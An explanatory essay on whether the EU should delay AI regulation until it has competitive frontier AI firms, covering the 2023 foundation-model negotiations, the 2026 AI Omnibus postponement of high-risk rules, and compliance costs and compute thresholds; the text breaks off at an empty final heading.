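# Should Europe delay AI regulation until it has competitive frontier AI firms of its own?

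## What did each side want in the 2023 dispute over foundation models?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It binds anyone who sells or deploys AI in the EU, wherever they are based. The frontier firms, whose models are at or near the highest capability available, are American and Chinese. Since 2023, European politicians, founders and campaigners have argued about whether the EU should hold back binding rules until its own companies can compete. The dispute began in the last weeks of negotiation over the Act and returned in the campaign that led the EU to postpone part of the law in 2026. Few participants have explicitly asked for a delay "until Europe has champions". Most asked for something milder, though the two positions are easily confused.

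### How foundation models entered the law

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it based duties on how AI is used. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring. Systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, or built into regulated products would count as high-risk and carry heavy duties. Most other uses would carry light duties or none. In *Artificial intelligence*, Thierry Breton (2023), the commissioner responsible, likened certifying a medical system to approving a car model before it goes on the road.

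A model that can draft a letter, write code and summarise a patient's notes fits badly into that scheme because it has no particular use until somebody gives it one. The Council, where member governments sit under a chair that rotates every six months, changed its position more than once. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Slovenian chair first added an article leaving general-purpose AI outside the Act unless someone put it to a regulated use. The French chair reversed this in 2022 by proposing duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system, and the Czech chair went further.

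OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament added the term "foundation model" to its version of the AI Act and imposed duties on developers of such models, regardless of how the models were used.

The next stage was the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission reconcile their versions of an EU law. The result passes only if Parliament and a qualified majority of governments accept it. By 24 October 2023 the negotiators seemed close to a tiered scheme. Every developer of a foundation model would have to document it and show respect for copyright, and developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess systemic risks and submit to audits. Parliament had by then given up its demand for the same rules for all. In Taylor Wessing's reading, the stricter tier would have applied mainly to non-European companies.

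The scheme collapsed on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules on foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. Four governments representing over 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. These three comfortably exceeded the population threshold and needed one more government to join them.

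### What France, Germany and Italy asked for

Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a non-paper (an informal position document circulated during a negotiation). They began by acknowledging the need for "a comprehensive regulation of AI systems" and welcoming the Commission's original proposal. They wanted rules that would leave room for new ideas and new competitors, "so that European players can emerge and carry our voice and values". This is the closest the document comes to an argument about European champions, and the governments used it to ask for lighter rules within a law they said they wanted.

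Their principle was that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, which developers would have to publish for each model, explaining how it works, what it can do and where it fails. The card would include details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The codes could follow principles that the G7 countries were drawing up at the time.

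An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would be able to report a developer that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations.

The governments proposed that "no sanctions would be applied initially." Sanctions might follow an observation period "of a defined duration", but only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements, others reported the breaches, the developers failed to correct them, and an impact assessment had then identified how to respond. The governments did not say how long the period should last or tie its end to the progress of European companies. Harder rules would have depended on misconduct by developers, whether or not Europe had a rival to OpenAI.

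In the strangest clause, the governments declared themselves "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models". Two tiers would have put the heavier obligations on the American leaders and spared the Europeans behind them, so this looks like the wrong thing to oppose if the aim was to shelter European entrants. The governments may have objected on principle, since if risk lies in applications, no model deserves special duties for being powerful. Another possible explanation is that a company hoping to reach the top tier would not want to face new obligations there. The document is consistent with both explanations.

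German ministers were open about wanting Europe to compete in AI. Volker Wissing, then digital minister, told Reuters that Europe must regulate applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide" (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). French President Emmanuel Macron drew almost the same distinction on 17 November, when he asked for regulation that was "controlled, not punitive" (Manila Bulletin, *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation*, 2023).

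### The companies behind the governments

Two start-ups pressed for this outcome, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral AI in Paris, which was only a few months old. Mistral had shared a stage with Macron in June 2023, four weeks after its founding, when it had raised $113 million and had no product (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity*).

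Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the company's case in a post that Willison (2023) preserved. He described a foundation model as the engine behind an application and wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He compared it to the C programming language, which nobody regulates even though criminals can write malware in it; the law targets the malware. Cédric O was France's digital minister until May 2022 and then became a co-founder, shareholder and public-affairs adviser of Mistral. He was still making this argument in May 2026, when he told a French parliamentary inquiry that the law forbids hitting people but does not restrict hammers. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, answered that a hammer does not decide where you strike (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026). The two sides disagree about how closely a model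 resembles such tools. The analogies hold if a model is inert until someone uses it, and they weaken to the extent that its builder has already fixed much of its behaviour.

Aleph Alpha's position is less clear. On 24 October 2023 the company signed a joint statement, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), whose signatories said they were not opposed to tiers. They objected to sorting models by computing power because, they said, the amount of computation used in training has "no impact on the potential risk" and no correlation with capability. The claim about capability goes too far, since models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, but it is fair to say that computation does not measure danger. Their counter-proposal was fairly demanding. All developers would document their models and test them internally.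 Those who published their models and risk documentation would have no further obligations, while those who kept them closed would need outside testers before release and independent audits afterwards.

That is much stricter than what the three governments proposed a few weeks later. It is also hard to reconcile with lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Aleph Alpha insisted in those papers that the law should regulate only the application of models, not the models themselves. Before the deal, Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, warned that the outcome could be "existential for us", according to Eulerpool. The company's tone was milder afterwards. Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the compromise while warning that vague legal terms might hurt smaller providers, and Andrulis told MLex that earlier drafts had been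 "much worse" (*EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*).

Critics were most concerned about the companies' access to government. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In December the French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of swaying the government's position while O profited from the company. O's shares had reportedly earned €23 million, and France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues. Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, replied that policing conflicts of interest was that authority's job and that the government had "listened to all stakeholders", according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023). His reply did not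 address the facts of O's holding.

Corporate Europe Observatory contrasted O's lobbying with a remark O made as minister in 2022, "we need more regulation". O told an inquiry under oath in 2026 that "mes positions n'ont pas changé d'un iota" (my positions have not changed one iota), arguing that the provisions aimed at the technology itself appeared only in September 2023. The dates contradict this. Parliament adopted its foundation-model duties in June 2023, and an industry letter that O helped to launch attacked the draft that same month. But O also told the inquiry that the Act's levels of risk were fine, that some high-risk rules should be tougher, and that the EU was wrong to postpone them. O has been more consistent than the critics allow, though less than O claims.

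In February 2024, after negotiators had settled the text, Mistral announced a partnership under which Microsoft would invest €15 million and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal had been in preparation during the negotiations, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, and the investment was small compared with the $113 million Mistral had raised the summer before. But the partnership did damage the claim that lighter rules would make Europe independent of American technology, because the company most often named as proof now relied on an American company to reach customers.

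### Parliament's answer

Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for Parliament. The text they had steered through in June included their reasoning in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They argued that fairness requires a foundation model's developer to bear some of the responsibility, because a company that builds on the model has no control over how it was made and the developer holds most of the power in the relationship.

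A small firm in Milan might sell software for screening job applicants, built on a large American model. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the firm must manage risks, document its system and show that it is accurate. If the model ranks women lower because of something in its training data, the firm cannot inspect the data or retrain the model. Under the non-paper, it would have had a model card for information about the model.

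Jascha Bareis put the complaint most sharply in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), arguing that the three governments' plan would move compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. Bareis also asked how a rule can be mandatory without enforcement. The first point is stronger because it counters the industrial argument for the plan. Europe has far more companies building on models than making them, so a rule that protects Mistral may burden the rest. On the second point, Bareis wrote that the plan included no external check, which overlooks the governance body and the publication of suspected breaches, though both were weak checks. An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) that the non-paper was "a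 declaration of war".

Breton had also argued in June that "it is regulation that gives start-ups the legal certainty they need". On this view, a young company can plan around a clear law and show it to customers. Aleph Alpha's complaint about undefined terms was in effect that the Act might not be clear enough to provide that certainty.

### The December compromise

On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers, softened the duties, and replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term the law now uses. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after about 36 hours of talks.

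Under the Act as adopted, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give usable information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence escape the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. Above that line a provider must also test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the Commission as well. (O told the inquiry that a developer needs authorisation above the threshold. The Act does not require one.)

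Parliament got binding law instead of the code the three governments had wanted, along with the two tiers they had opposed and the power to fine. The Act itself also set the threshold, which the Council had wanted the Commission to define. The governments and the start-ups got a much shorter list of duties. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the negotiators deleted most of the obligations Parliament had proposed, including fundamental-rights checks. The group wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was then the only system above the threshold. The lighter rules for open-source models suited Mistral, which was giving its models away at the time. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

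Macron was less content. On 11 December, three days after the deal, he gave a speech at an innovation event in Toulouse that remains the plainest statement of the case for waiting. The Financial News Agency's account, which is fuller than Brussels Signal's but has been translated more than once, shows that he was objecting to the rules on foundation models, which he expected to be the strictest in the world while Britain had none. In that account, he said Europe can choose to regulate faster and harder than its main competitors, "but we're going to regulate something we're no longer producing or inventing", and that this is "never a good idea". The headline of Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* makes the speech sound like a rejection of AI regulation as such. That report also quotes him as saying "We are very far from the Chinese and the Americans",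 and that "If we lose leaders or pioneers because of that", the EU would have to reopen the rules.

Macron wanted Europe to check whether it was losing companies because of the law, and to revise the law only if it was. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for competition, replied later that month that the Act gave developers certainty, since "you know exactly what you are going to look for", as quoted in Slashdot's *EU Competition Chief Defends AI Act After Macron's Attack* (2023). France, Germany and Italy were reportedly discussing changes or a blocking vote. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

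### What "delay" can mean

People use "delay" to mean at least four different policies. One is to pass no law, which none of the main actors proposed in 2023. Another is to replace law with self-regulation. The non-paper proposed this only for foundation models, and the rest of the Act would have gone ahead.

Postponing the date of application leaves the law as adopted but delays its duties, so companies know what is coming and have longer to prepare. This was the demand of 2025 and the substance of the 2026 postponement. Finally, an authority can leave rules in force but decline to enforce them. A company that ignores them is still in breach, and its customers may still insist on compliance, but it faces no fine. The sanction-free period in the non-paper is similar, except that the rules would have come from a code.

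None of these amounts to waiting until European firms can compete. That stronger position needs an argument of its own, with four premises, all of which have to hold:

1. The rules weigh more on European entrants than on foreign leaders. "Regulation favours the big players," Mensch has said, in Paperjam, because the giants can spread the cost of lawyers and lobbyists more easily than a start-up can. The 10^25 threshold pulls the other way for as long as only the leaders cross it.
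2. This extra weight is a material cause of Europe's lag. A burden can be real and unequal and still explain very little. O, no friend of the model rules, told the 2026 inquiry that Europe's first problem is money.
3. Postponement would narrow the gap within a foreseeable time. Without some estimate here, "until" has no end date, and the governments of 2023 offered none even for their own observation period.
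4. The harm done in the meantime is acceptable, both to the people on whom companies use these systems and to the European businesses that build on models they cannot inspect.

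## Which parts of the AI Act has Europe postponed, and for what reasons?

The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI and left its rules on general-purpose models in place. It did so through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

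### What the AI Omnibus changed

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
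| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New prohibition on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

Article 113 of the AI Act sets the dates on which each part begins to apply. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote that article's points on prohibitions and high-risk systems but left point (b) unchanged, under which the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

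For some products the delay is longer than sixteen months. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and one unit lawfully sold in time exempts later copies of the same model. If the Milan firm from the previous section releases its applicant-screening software in November 2027, it could still be selling that version in 2032 without having met the high-risk requirements. Under the old timetable, it would have had to release the software before August 2026 to get the same exemption. Firms update software often, which will limit the effect, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

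The Omnibus also tightened the Act in two places. One is a new ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. A provider can break the ban without intending such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

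The other addition extends the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Office now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee AI in some fields, including policing, border control and banking. The AI Office is therefore the main supervisor of an assistant such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models.

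Other changes lighten the law permanently. Industrial machinery moves to its own safety legislation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Some concessions for small firms now extend to companies with up to 749 employees, within financial limits that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out.

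The result reverses what France, Germany and Italy asked for in their 2023 non-paper, which was binding rules on uses and self-regulation for models. The reasons are partly practical. The model rules needed one regulator, which existed, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, about three weeks before the rules applied. The high-risk rules needed detailed technical standards and working authorities in 27 countries, and much of that was missing in 2025.

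### Who asked for a pause, and for how long

The first industry campaign sought to change the AI Act rather than delay it. On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives sent Parliament an open letter, as Fortune (2023) reported. The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault, Meta's chief AI scientist, Mistral's three founders and Cédric O. They warned that Parliament's draft would drive companies and investors abroad, and that countries with the most powerful language models would gain "a decisive competitive advantage". In the letter, they proposed confining the law to "broad principles", with an expert body to apply them and adapt them as risks emerged. They also wrote that safety testing before the release of new models "must be enforced", which went further than the non-paper did five months later.

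Requests for a delay came in 2025, first from governments. Poland chaired the Council in the first half of that year and consulted business groups on simplifying digital law. Its report, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), included a suggestion to "stop the clock" on laws such as the AI Act where compliance tools like standards were not available. The EU had just postponed some sustainability rules in the same way.

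Ministers discussed a delay in Luxembourg on 6 June. The Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, proposed a two-year delay for some parts of the Act that did not yet apply, according to heise's *AI Regulation*. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to an extension because the standards were late. Denmark's Caroline Stage Olsen wanted a moratorium on new digital rules in general, a different request, since the AI Act was already law.

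Later that month, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). Besides a technical reason, he gave a competitive one, that applying the Act on schedule could "lead to Europe falling behind technologically" (Biometric Update, citing Politico).

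The companies followed with an open letter on 3 July, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). In the letter, published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, they asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models were due to take effect a month later, and the Code of Practice had not yet been published. The published list of signatories has 58 names, including Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the initiative.

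The signatories wrote that unclear and overlapping rules jeopardised "the development of European champions" as well as the ability of other industries to use AI. No other 2025 request came as close to arguing that Europe should delay regulation until it has champions, but this one still asked for a pause of fixed length. Mistral's Mensch asked in the letter for a delay to the high-risk rules, but O, a Mistral shareholder and adviser, later criticised the EU for granting one.

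Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, wanted to pause only the high-risk stage. In a speech on 16 September, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (Draghi, 2025), he said that the first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the codes of practice had made responsibilities clearer. He proposed that the pause last "until we better understand the drawbacks", without setting an end date. He did not explain how anyone would learn the drawbacks of rules that were not being applied. Evidence could come from trials or from companies preparing early, but he did not propose collecting it.

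Governments remained split. Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, asked the others about a postponement in a note of 23 September, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. France and Germany supported a twelve-month delay for high-risk systems at a summit in Berlin on 18 November, according to Brandstätter (2025) in *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*, and their backing may have been decisive. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, argued that companies needed time to adapt and should not face legal uncertainty in the meantime, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. The Commission published its proposal the day after the summit, so the summit cannot have prompted the drafting, but the two governments had been working towards a common position since the summer.

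Under that proposal, the high-risk duties would have started a set period after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council removed the condition and kept those dates as fixed deadlines that companies could plan around. Parliament had asked for clear dates when it adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final vote in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

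### From Breton to Virkkunen

In 2023, Thierry Breton defended the Act as a source of legal certainty for start-ups. More broadly, the EU had expected for a decade that comprehensive and stable digital rules would encourage growth, according to Mark MacCarthy and Kenneth Propp in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (2025).

Breton left the Commission in September 2024. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative, took over digital policy that December with a brief to simplify. At the Luxembourg meeting, she warned that merely discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules. But she also said, heise reported, that the EU "should not rule out postponing parts" of the law if the standards came late.

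IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that in July the Commission was still keeping to the timetable despite requests for a delay from Poland, the Czech Republic and industry. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) found no "stop the clock" for the AI Act in a draft of the simplification package, but Virkkunen proposed one on 19 November.

The policy changed more than the language used to justify it. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the Omnibus through Parliament, defended it as "establishing legal certainty by extending certain timelines", in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release on the vote. Breton had given legal certainty as the reason to have the law at all. Both arguments can be right, because a firm benefits from knowing the rules but does not know them until the documents that explain how to comply are finished.

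### How much did American pressure matter?

American companies lobbied over the Code of Practice and, separately, over the high-risk dates, but they split on whether to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, as did the European firms Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright provisions. The Code is voluntary, so companies face no penalty for refusing to sign, but those that refuse must show another way that they meet the same legal duties.

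American business groups, like Poland, wanted the high-risk dates delayed. The US Chamber of Commerce "strongly supports the delay", Helzer and Torres (2025) wrote on the day of the Luxembourg meeting. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include the largest American technology companies, asked for a suspension to give companies "a fair chance to comply and compete", as Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and European trade associations had attended the round table that Poland held in April 2025, but Poland's report does not identify who suggested stopping the clock.

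The Trump administration pressed more openly. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. In August President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and laws on online services and markets, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. He did not single out the AI Act.

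The Commission has maintained throughout that its digital laws are not open to negotiation with Washington. At a meeting late that August, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also rejected foreign interference in those laws, according to Agence Europe. But their governments used the same meeting to announce a joint proposal to simplify EU law on AI and data. A government can resist American demands and still want lighter rules for domestic reasons, so it is hard to tell from the outcome alone whether American pressure influenced it.

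The best evidence against a decisive American role is that the rules on general-purpose models, the subject of the US government's letter and Meta's refusal, took effect on time. The EU instead postponed the part that European manufacturers, several governments and Draghi had singled out. The American companies may still have influenced the rest. In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that had tracked Aleph Alpha's meetings with ministers, attributed much of the Omnibus to lobbying by large technology companies. A match between a company's requests and the Commission's proposals justifies a closer look, but it is weak proof of cause when the Czech, Polish and Swedish governments had publicly requested the same thing.

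### Missing standards or lost competitiveness?

The lawmakers' official reason, given in the Omnibus's recitals, was that the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. They said keeping the August 2026 date would therefore have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". They added that the changes would not reduce protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

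A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into terms a company can test. For example, the AI Act requires the Milan firm's software to be suitably accurate. A standard would describe how to measure and document accuracy, and a firm that followed it would be presumed to comply. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request, and they had not finished. Without the standards, the firm can still comply, but it has to design its own tests and hope the regulator accepts them.

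The standards argument for delay has merit, but it is weaker than ministers made it sound. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act's negotiation as an adviser in Parliament, pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and the Act can legally apply without them. It does need enforcement bodies in the member states, and many governments had not set theirs up. Caroli considered these national delays the more substantial factor. Some of the governments that asked for a pause were therefore asking for relief from their own lateness. Agence Europe reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, called the debate a "vicious circle" because talk of a pause can lead governments to put off appointing authorities.

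Politicians cited competitiveness more openly outside the legal text. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who led work on the Omnibus with McNamara, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button" so that technology companies could be built in Europe and stay there. In its statement on adoption, the Council presented the law as a step towards "a more competitive European Union" and traced it to Draghi's report.

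Missing standards can explain the new dates, but not the exemption for machinery, the concessions for mid-sized companies or the weaker duty on staff training. Competitiveness was also a motive, but the firms lawmakers had in mind were mostly not frontier firms. The relief goes chiefly to companies that make or use AI for particular tasks, including manufacturers such as Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, whose chiefs had signed the July letter. Lawmakers left the duties on models unchanged, though they would have started there if they had mainly wanted to help Europe's model developers catch up with OpenAI.

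### Opposite complaints about the result

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies automated decisions, joined other organisations in condemning the delay. In *The AI Omnibus* it objected that the EU had reopened the law even though some of its most important safeguards "have not even started to apply". It would have preferred guidance, money for enforcement and faster work on standards. The objection casts doubt on the recital's promise of undiminished protection. A job applicant rejected by a biased system in 2027 can still use discrimination and data protection law, but cannot rely on the AI Act's high-risk duties for employers and developers, because they do not yet apply. The same may be true after 2027 if the exemption for existing products covers the system.

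The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo thinks the AI Act over-regulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo blames the law's design. One set of standards has to serve hospitals, schools and police forces, and a standard that works for one may mean little to another. Some products need assessment under several laws at once, and few bodies are qualified to do it. Raposo argues that moving the date "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain", which favours companies with the lawyers and money to manage uncertainty.

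Raposo also objects that few developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 computing operations. This seems the least damaging of the criticisms, because a developer near that threshold has paid for the computing and can count it. The Omnibus also does slightly more than "cosmetic" suggests. Lawmakers told the Commission to request standards that satisfy both the AI Act and product-safety law, and they simplified how assessment bodies qualify. Raposo grants that the simpler qualification process may help in theory but doubts that enough qualified bodies will exist.

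This criticism applies most strongly to the standards. Lawmakers dropped the clause that would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the completion of the standards, so the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 whether or not CEN and CENELEC have finished. If the standards are not ready by then, companies will face the problem that justified the first postponement, and the EU will have to apply the rules anyway or amend the law again.

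## Do AI rules keep European firms from reaching the frontier?

Delaying AI regulation makes sense only if the rules burden European entrants more than foreign leaders, if that burden helps explain Europe's lag, and if lifting it for a while would let Europe catch up. Events since 2023 allow at least a rough check of all three claims.

### What a model developer has to do

Developers of models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations mostly have to do paperwork. Every developer needs a copyright policy. Under the Code of Practice, this means respecting robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers should leave alone, and giving rights holders a way to complain, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

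Developers must test models above the threshold and reduce their risks. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that a developer can contest the classification by showing that its model lacks "high impact capabilities" or poses no systemic risk despite having them.

A developer can estimate in advance which side a model will fall on:

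training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations each parameter takes part in when the model processes a token, plus about four more when training corrects the model. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations and stays below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the extra duties apply.

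Companies that only adapt somebody else's model rarely become responsible for it as developers. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the Commission expects them to take on that responsibility when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the larger model above, that threshold would be 4 × 10^24 operations, and few start-ups fine-tune on that scale.

Mistral is the only European developer known to be near or above the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and that Mistral Large 2, released that July, took 2.1 × 10^25. It labels both estimates low-precision, and the first is too close to the threshold to show whether the model crossed it. Epoch's list stops around mid-2025, before Mistral Large 4, the company's current flagship. Mistral trained that model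 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, for about two months according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, around 40% of its rated speed, the total would be about 2 × 10^25. At half that speed, the total would be about at the threshold. So although the threshold looked in 2023 as though it would spare European companies, it probably now applies to the most successful of them.

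### The €29,300 estimate

Critics of the Act most readily quote a compliance cost of about €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. Lily Haak of the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, recently took the figure from a website called SQ Magazine, according to 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*. It originally comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, which Andrea Renda and colleagues carried out for the Commission in 2021. They imagined a system that cost €170,000 to develop and priced five requirements, which add up to €29,277: €2,763 for training data, €4,390 for documentation, €3,627 for information to users, €7,764 for human oversight and €10,733 for accuracy and robustness.

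That total assumes the company did none of this work before the law required it. The Commission's 2021 proposal used a much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000. But the study priced a quality management system separately, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. That cost would be the main concern for the Milan firm with its applicant-screening software.

The study looked at products such as hiring software and predates the duties on general-purpose models, so none of these numbers measures the cost of building a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, and €29,300 is negligible by comparison.

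### A delay helps the leaders too

The AI Act applies to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic when they sell in Europe, just as it applies to Mistral. If the EU had granted the two-year pause on the rules for AI models that European executives requested in July 2025, the American companies would have had it too. The postponement of the high-risk rules gave an American vendor of hiring software the same sixteen extra months as a firm in Milan. Haak objects to the Act largely on behalf of American software companies.

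Mistral's Mensch has replied that the same duties are a heavier burden for smaller firms. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance above the threshold costs $10 million a year. In February 2026 Mistral's annualized revenue was a little over $400 million, according to the *Financial Times*, and Anthropic put its own at $14 billion. Compliance would then take about 2.5% of Mistral's revenue, roughly 35 times the 0.07% it would take of Anthropic's. A start-up may also have to pay for compliance before it has any customers.

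This fixed cost does put entrants at a real disadvantage, as advocates of delay argue. The calculation somewhat overstates the disadvantage, because the leaders release more models and have more to assess. The cost is also small compared with the other costs of competing. Ten million dollars is about 0.3% of the money Mistral raised in September 2026. Lawmakers could also relieve small firms of this cost without postponing the law, by giving them lighter duties and leaving the leaders' obligations unchanged.

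### What open-source developers objected to

Hugging Face, a New York company with French founders, runs the main public library of AI models. In July 2023, it joined GitHub, the research collective EleutherAI and others in publishing *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They complained that Parliament's draft would impose duties designed for large commercial developers on volunteers and academics, and that its limits on real-world testing would hinder research. They wanted duties proportionate to the developer, and assurance that publishing a component in a public repository would not by itself make its author subject to the law.

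Open-source advocates got much of what they asked for in the final Act. It exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules, and most open-source tool-makers don't have to sign agreements with the companies that use their work. Openly licensed models still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, which can be awkward for a project with no legal department.

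Anyone can download Mistral's Large 4, but the model probably doesn't benefit from the open-source exemption because it is likely to be above the threshold. Its licence would be a problem even if the model were below it. Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that companies must buy a commercial licence to offer the model as a service. The Commission's guidelines do not treat licences with that kind of restriction as open source.

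### Did regulation cause the lag?

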